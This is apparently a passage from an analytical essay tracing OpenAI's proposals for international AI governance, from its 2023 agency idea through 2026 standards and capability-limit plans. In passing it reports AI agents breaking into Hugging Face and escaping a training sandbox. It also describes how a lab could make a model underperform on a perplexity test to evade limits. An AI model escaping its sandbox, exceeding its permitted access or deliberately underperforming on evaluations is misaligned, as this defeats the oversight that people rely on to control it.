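Another possibility is that OpenAI had given up very little in 2023, since its proposal exempted the systems it was already selling. Hao made a similar argument about the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that OpenAI co-founded that year, telling Kuo that its warnings about future models were "a really great way" to distract Washington from current models' effects on copyright, labor and the environment.

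OpenAI's lobbying in Brussels fits this account. In June 2023, while Altman was touring the world calling for global regulation, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) made public documents that TIME had obtained through freedom of information requests. In September 2022, OpenAI had sent European officials a seven-page paper about the EU's planned AI Act, arguing that GPT-3, the model that preceded ChatGPT, was not "high risk" by itself. That label would have brought strict requirements on transparency and human oversight.

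OpenAI also opposed an amendment that would have applied the label to systems whose text or images could pass for human work. The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 omitted the amendment. It put general-purpose models in a separate category with fewer duties, which OpenAI told TIME it had supported. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now summed up the paper as "trust us to self-regulate". OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its views and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

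Many readers took this as proof of hypocrisy, which isn't quite right, because the paper came eight months before the 2023 proposal and concerned weaker systems of the kind the proposal openly exempted. OpenAI consistently favored strict rules for future superintelligence and light ones for current products, a position that was also very convenient for the company.

But the proposal would eventually have restricted OpenAI itself, which was trying to build systems above the threshold. A yearly limit on the growth of capability would have constrained the leading companies most. Perhaps OpenAI found strict rules harder to support as they came closer to applying to its own systems. The timing is consistent with this, since Lehane wrote in 2025 that the industry was approaching AGI while asking for tests to stay voluntary. It is also consistent with OpenAI having sincerely changed its mind about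 regulation.

A much darker account of OpenAI's attitude to governments appeared in April 2026, in a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. According to PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan*, Page Hedley, a policy adviser, had presented ways to avoid a global AI arms race. Greg Brockman reportedly suggested that OpenAI could instead make money from the rivalry between great powers, including China and Russia, perhaps by getting them to bid against each other. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, called it "a prisoner’s dilemma", a situation in which each side acts out of fear of the others and all end up worse off. Each country would have to pay because it would be dangerous to be the one that hadn't.

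OpenAI called this description of the discussions "ridiculous" and said that people had at most "batted around" high-level ideas for encouraging cooperation between nations. The New Yorker, which says it reviewed documents from the time, reported that executives liked the plan and dropped it only after employees discussed quitting.

PC Gamer gives no year for the plan, but Clark left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic in 2021, so the discussions took place at least two years before the 2023 proposal. The account also comes from Clark, who now works for a competitor. Still, if the report is accurate, Brockman, one of the proposal's three authors, had once seen rivalry between governments as a source of income. That doesn't mean he was insincere in 2023.

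### Who left and who stayed

Several people behind the 2023 post later left OpenAI or its board. Helen Toner, whom the post thanks, resigned from the board in November 2023, after the directors fired Altman and he returned. Ilya Sutskever, one of the three authors, left in May 2024 and later founded his own AI company. The post also thanks John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who left in August 2024, and Miles Brundage, a policy adviser who left that October.

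None of the commentators discussed here concludes that the proposed international agency lost its supporters inside OpenAI. Hao notes that the op-ed came after the crisis over Altman's firing, but doesn't say that the crisis caused the change. The Center for AI Policy mentions resignations by safety researchers only as evidence against Altman.

The dates don't support the idea very well either. Schulman and Brundage left after the op-ed. Altman called for the coalition a week before OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure. Toner resigned early enough, but Altman was still recommending the agency six months later.

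Altman and Brockman, two of the proposal's three authors, stayed at OpenAI, and Brockman's public position moved at least as far as Altman's. In August 2025 Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political fund that can spend unlimited sums on elections). According to Transformer, it raised over $100 million and opposes policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". The departures may have removed some internal critics, but they can't explain why Altman and Brockman changed their own public positions.

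### The case for starting with a coalition

Altman may also have concluded that a coalition was the better way to reach an international regime. O'Keefe (2024), a former OpenAI employee, had made that argument in *Chips for Peace* two weeks before the op-ed. O'Keefe took Eisenhower's nuclear policy as the model. In a 1953 speech, Eisenhower used the US lead in nuclear technology to offer other countries its peaceful benefits, and the speech laid the foundation for later rules and institutions. O'Keefe argued that the United States and its allies could do the same with AI because they control most of the supply chain for advanced chips.

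Members of the coalition would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and keep dangerous systems away from non-members, partly through export controls. The shared benefits would compensate countries for accepting regulation, and the export controls would stop outsiders from undercutting members. A country that broke the rules could lose access to chips.

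O'Keefe doubted that governments would soon let an international body regulate their AI companies directly. In O'Keefe's plan, a central organization would instead set safety standards, and each member would write them into its own law. The organization's experts could inspect or evaluate members, and members could review one another. The plan keeps much of what OpenAI wanted in 2023, but the countries with the chips would agree first and then use the chips to bring in the rest.

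O'Keefe does not discuss Altman, so the article can't show what Altman was thinking. Altman's 2023 Senate testimony, which already relied on American power over chips, is better evidence. O'Keefe's argument is a good defence of a coalition, but not of the one Altman proposed in 2024. Altman asked for security, infrastructure and export rules, but did not ask members to regulate their own frontier developers, which is O'Keefe's first commitment.

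The nuclear precedent also fits poorly with a coalition of like-minded countries, because the Soviet Union was a founding member of the IAEA. O'Keefe saw this difficulty and left open whether China could join, warning that the plan would be "seriously weakened" without China if China built its own chip industry.

Critics think such a coalition could start the race it is supposed to win. Wright (2023) warned in the subtitle of *The AI revolution calls for a foreign policy revolution* that a cold war between the two AI superpowers was "a recipe for apocalypse". The piece appeared in June 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI's proposal. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) develops the argument, though it discusses US-China competition in general and not Altman's plan.

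They warn first that the United States might lose a race to superintelligence, and then that the race could lead to war. AI is harder to count than missiles, so each side could misjudge the other's strength and go to war expecting to win, or strike early because it feared falling behind. They also expect competitors to neglect safety until humanity loses control of the systems. In their view, China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, so American policy could provoke a race that isn't inevitable.

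Transformer reports that the Chinese government's main AI plan does not mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through the economy. It also reports that Beijing has made no concerted effort to centralize computing power, which a state project to build AGI would need. A critic quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) argues that the real race to AGI is mostly between American companies. A published plan can't rule out a secret project. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek do say they want to build AGI, but they have far less money for it than their American rivals.

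Talk of an AI race can also weaken the people in China who would be needed for a safety agreement. Sacks was in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant at a meeting there said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

Whether a coalition would have this effect probably depends on its terms. O'Keefe wanted members to regulate themselves and left open a way for China to join. In its 2025 proposals, OpenAI asked for voluntary tests at home and a ban on Chinese AI infrastructure abroad, which would give Beijing little reason to believe the coalition was about safety.

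## Did OpenAI return to the idea in 2026?

OpenAI returned to the idea only in part. Altman and his colleagues called for an international AI body several times in 2026, and in June they wanted it to be able to slow frontier development, a power missing from the 2024 op-ed and from OpenAI's requests in 2025. But they mostly wanted the United States to lead the body, and they did not renew the 2023 proposal for international inspectors. OpenAI's most detailed plan, from September, explicitly excludes licences, which Altman had asked the Senate for in 2023.

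### The agency comes back, November 2025 to June 2026

OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) appeared on November 6, a few weeks after Lehane urged the White House to guard against burdensome international rules. OpenAI wanted little extra regulation for AI about as capable as that year's systems. It doubted that ordinary regulation would achieve much for superintelligence, and expected to need close coordination with agencies of several countries, such as their safety institutes. It also raised the question of "whether the whole field should slow development" as systems came closer to improving themselves. But it named no international body, and it wanted the frontier labs to agree on safety standards among themselves.

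Altman brought the agency up again on February 19, 2026, at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. He said early versions of true superintelligence might be only a couple of years away. Near the end, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* (2026), he said that "the world may need something like the IAEA" to coordinate AI internationally. Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* reported this under a headline about a global AI regulator, which overstated his remark.

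Altman added that the body should be able to respond rapidly as circumstances change. This requirement was new, and the IAEA is a strange model for it because the agency has to refer breaches to the Security Council, where a single veto can block action. He also warned in New Delhi that centralizing AI in "one company or country could lead to ruin". That warning is awkward for the US-led designs that followed, although leading a regulator is different from owning the technology.

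The first of these came on May 13, hours before President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Beijing, when Lehane told reporters that OpenAI would support a US-led global body that included China. According to the Bloomberg report in Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026), he compared the body to the IAEA and suggested building it by connecting CAISI with other countries' AI safety institutes. Fourteen months earlier, he had put China in the lowest tier of his export plan. Washington could admit China to a safety body and still refuse to sell it chips, so the two positions are compatible, but Lehane was no longer treating China only as a competitor.

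At the same briefing, Lehane said OpenAI wanted the United States to require government researchers to evaluate cutting-edge models. In March 2025 he had wanted such testing to be voluntary. The Trump administration was preparing an order that emphasized voluntary review, so OpenAI was asking for more regulation than the administration was offering. That makes the request hard to explain as an attempt to please Washington.

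On June 8 Altman and Jakub Pachocki, who had succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, went further in *Built for broad benefit* (2026). They wrote that OpenAI had "long believed" there should ultimately be an international organization to coordinate the leading AI efforts and reduce catastrophic risk. One of its goals, they wrote, should be to let the world act together, "including slowing frontier development when needed". They thought this necessary because companies and countries find it hard to escape the incentives to compete. They did not say who would lead the organization, whether China would join, or how anyone would inspect a lab or enforce a slowdown.

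The record only partly supports the phrase "long believed." Altman recommended an agency in 2023 and again as late as May 2024, and he never disowned the idea. But OpenAI left it out of both of its 2025 submissions to the White House, so if the company still believed in an agency, it did not believe strongly enough to ask for one.

The same post lists building an automated AI researcher as one of OpenAI's three main goals. Altman and Pachocki expected that by March 2028 AI systems might do a significant fraction of the company's research. So OpenAI planned to speed up AI development while calling for a body that could slow it down. They defended this by arguing that alignment, the problem of making AI do what people intend, is a hard research problem that researchers will need AI's help to solve. This argument holds only if the automated researchers improve safety at least as fast as they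 improve capability, and Altman and Pachocki offered no test for this.

### The US-led forum

Altman took the idea to heads of government on June 17, at a lunch during the summit of the G7, which does not include China. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) reports that he was the first chief executive to speak, and that the group discussed an international forum, potentially led by the United States, to set standards for advanced models.

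Altman published the plan in the Financial Times on July 1. The forum would set accepted standards, provide impartial expert analysis of capabilities and risks, and make the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). Government representatives and independent experts would take part. He also hoped the forum would restrain the labs so that competition for business did not push them into "unsafe racing". He based the forum partly on aviation safety rules and, according to it-daily's *Global rules for artificial intelligence*, the IAEA.

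The 2023 proposal gave countries no particular reason to join, and the offer of access fixes that. The forum could also cut off anyone who broke the rules. This would hurt a country that depends on American models, but China has its own developers. American companies were already complaining in May, according to Claims Journal, that Chinese developers were using the outputs of American models to build rival systems at a fraction of the cost. If they were right, China was getting some of the benefits of membership without joining.

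At the summit, the companies asked governments to share some oversight responsibilities with them through a common framework for setting standards. On the day the op-ed appeared, Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) advised the G7 to accept, provided that governments and civil society also took part in writing the standards and that somebody could enforce them. The second condition matters more, because a company that helps to write a standard but faces no penalty for ignoring it has given up very little.

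### September: standards for AI that builds AI

OpenAI's proposals became more urgent after July, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test. On September 9, Lehane (2026) asked Congress in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* for mandatory safety rules for the handful of labs that build the most capable systems. He also wanted governments to agree on when and how development should "slow or stop". He endorsed four California bills, some of which he admitted OpenAI had not previously supported, and encouraged states to keep legislating until Congress acted. A year earlier, OpenAI had asked California to accept a federal agreement as compliance with the state's rules.

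Lehane was particularly concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the next round of research. Progress could speed up with each round, and people could lose the ability to oversee research they no longer understand. Lehane wrote that fully autonomous self-improvement was not happening and that OpenAI should not pursue it until it was safe. But AI agents could already do some research tasks that would take skilled people several days.

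AI self-improvement strengthens the case for the yearly limit on capability growth that OpenAI suggested in 2023, but it also makes the limit harder to enforce. Inspectors can detect a very large training run by counting chips. They would learn much less about a company whose AI was finding better training methods, because that work looks like ordinary computing from outside. They would need access to the inside of the lab to detect it.

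OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* followed on September 21. The United States would lead, working through CAISI and national industry bodies and building on a network of safety institutes in ten other countries, including Britain, India, Japan and Kenya. China is not among the ten. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, lists three areas that the standards could cover:

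- how to measure progress towards self-improvement, including how much research AI does autonomously inside a company
- which automated research should trigger immediate human review
- how to classify, track and report incidents, with common levels of severity

These are more practical than anything in the 2023 post, which did not explain how to measure a year's growth in capability. But OpenAI wrote that the standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements". Each government would decide whether to put them into law.

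OpenAI pointed to aviation as a field where countries share technical standards without giving up national authority. The comparison supports stricter rules than OpenAI proposed. National aviation authorities must certify an airliner before it can carry passengers, and other countries can refuse to let it land. The shared standards work because countries enforce them with licences and penalties. Governments could add both under OpenAI's plan, but OpenAI does not ask them to.

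Two days later Altman briefed the UN Security Council at its first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. He said that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable and that companies should not train a model without a strong case that it would stay under human control. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he wanted common standards partly so that countries could verify compliance. This was the closest he came in 2026 to the inspections OpenAI proposed in 2023. He also told the Council, "We have unilaterally slowed down in the past," and said OpenAI would do so again.

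In October Altman told employees about three proposals that the industry had discussed for developing AI safely, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. In one, a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips that train and run AI. That firm would use force to restrain other developers, whereas OpenAI had wanted a public authority to restrain them through inspections. Describing this outcome to staff does not mean that Altman endorsed it.

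### November: a limit on how smart AI can get

Altman and Brockman, who co-wrote the 2023 proposal and stayed at OpenAI, returned to superintelligence on November 30 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted frontier labs to agree to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Before passing each threshold, a lab would have to show that it had enough safeguards.

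They argued that labs need shared rules so that the cautious ones don't fall behind. As evidence, they wrote that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped a training sandbox (an isolated computing environment). But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

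For a common measure, they proposed perplexity, which OpenAI calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". Pachocki had suggested it a week earlier, while warning that AI-driven research could bring rapid breakthroughs in training as early as 2027, as Kanchwala, in *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, reports. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then

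perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A perfect predictor scores 1. A model with a score of 10 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

A perplexity limit has one big advantage over the 2023 compute threshold. More efficient algorithms can keep a training run under a compute limit, but a perplexity limit would still cover the finished model. The disadvantage is that perplexity can't be measured from satellite images or electricity bills, so someone has to test the model.

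O'Shei (2026) objects in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* that the score depends on how a model divides text into tokens. Suppose two models each give a 1,000-character passage a total probability of 2⁻⁸⁰⁰. The first divides it into 200 tokens and scores 2⁴, or 16. The second divides it into 400 tokens and scores 2², or 4, although it predicted the passage no better. Averaging over characters instead of tokens easily fixes this, giving both models 0.8 bits per character. The labs would still have to agree on a test text that none of their models had seen in training.

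O'Shei also objects that good text prediction does not correlate cleanly with real-world risk and can't show what an agent will do once it has access to other software. This objection is harder to answer, though Altman and Brockman partly allowed for it by tying the first threshold to whether people can still monitor what models do.

Perplexity is also an odd way to compare AI with people, because language models have been better than people at predicting the next token for years. Companies normally want their models to do well on tests, but a company close to the ceiling would want its model to look worse, and it is easy to make a model predict text badly. Inspectors would therefore need access to the original model, not just a score from the company.

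Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the post a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That is too harsh on the principle, but it is a fairly good description of a limit without a number. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, compared the news to a satirical headline because Altman runs one of the companies setting the pace. Hours earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks and wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. These commitments are small and voluntary, but outsiders can at least tell whether Anthropic has broken them.

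### The proposals compared

In the table, "not mentioned" describes the text itself, and "not reported" means that press accounts of it do not cover the point.

| Text | Who leads | China | What triggers the rules | Inspection | Slowing development | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 proposal | Not mentioned | Not named, but "any effort" would include it | Capability, or resources such as compute | Yes, with audits | Yes, a yearly limit on growth | The authority; no penalty mentioned |
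| 2024 op-ed | United States | Outside the coalition, but in dialogue | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Lehane, May 13, 2026 | United States | Potential member | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Altman and Pachocki, June 8 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Yes, "when needed" | Not mentioned |
| Altman's Financial Times op-ed, July 1 | United States | Not reported | Not reported | Expert analysis of capabilities and risks | A check on racing | The forum, by controlling access |
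| OpenAI's standards plan, September 21 | United States, through CAISI | Not among the ten countries named | Capability benchmarks | Measurement and incident reports | Not reported | Each government, if it chooses |
| Altman and Brockman, November 30 | Labs agree on limits | Not reported | Capability thresholds, with perplexity as the measure | No checker named | Yes, until safeguards are adequate | Not mentioned |

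Most of what OpenAI wanted in 2023 reappears in 2026, but it is spread across separate proposals. The organization Altman and Pachocki proposed could slow development, but it would have no inspectors to find out who was ignoring the order. Altman and Brockman proposed thresholds without an outside body to apply them. The September plan has the most institutions and procedures, but OpenAI made it voluntary for every government.

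### What governments had done by December 2026

The main obstacle to a US-led body may be opposition from the US government itself. White House officials had indicated before May that they would reject worldwide governance of AI. In September, ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reported the executives' appeal alongside Trump's statement that the United States "rejects" the global approach. Domestically, however, the administration was moving towards more oversight. By October, according to The Information, it was setting up its first system for policing developers of superintelligence.

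Washington was more open to talking to Beijing directly. Before Trump's visit in May, US officials said they would explore a new channel for regular talks with China about AI. Xi was due at the White House on September 24, the day after Altman spoke at the UN. Such a channel would be closer to the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow than to an inspectorate, but neither country would have to accept the other's leadership. OpenAI's plans would require China to accept American leadership, and none of the 2026 texts explains why Beijing would agree.

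The United Nations offered a forum that no single country leads. Its first dialogue on AI governance, held in Geneva on July 6 and 7, brought together all 193 member states, companies, researchers and civil society. Secretary-General Guterres called for a global system of governance. Brookings saw a widening divide between the United States and China in that summer's AI summits. The next session is in New York in May 2027, about a year before OpenAI expects AI to be doing a significant fraction of its research.

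Constantin notes that in July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies called in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, for the US government to back an international effort to pace automated AI development. Companies had meanwhile started on standards of their own. Lehane wrote in September that OpenAI would work with other frontier labs on voluntary standards "with or without government support", starting with how they monitor their models. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes a related effort called Appia, which aims to make safety practices compatible across organizations, countries and the supply chain. Lehane said industry standards should complement mandatory federal rules, which Congress had not yet passed when he wrote.
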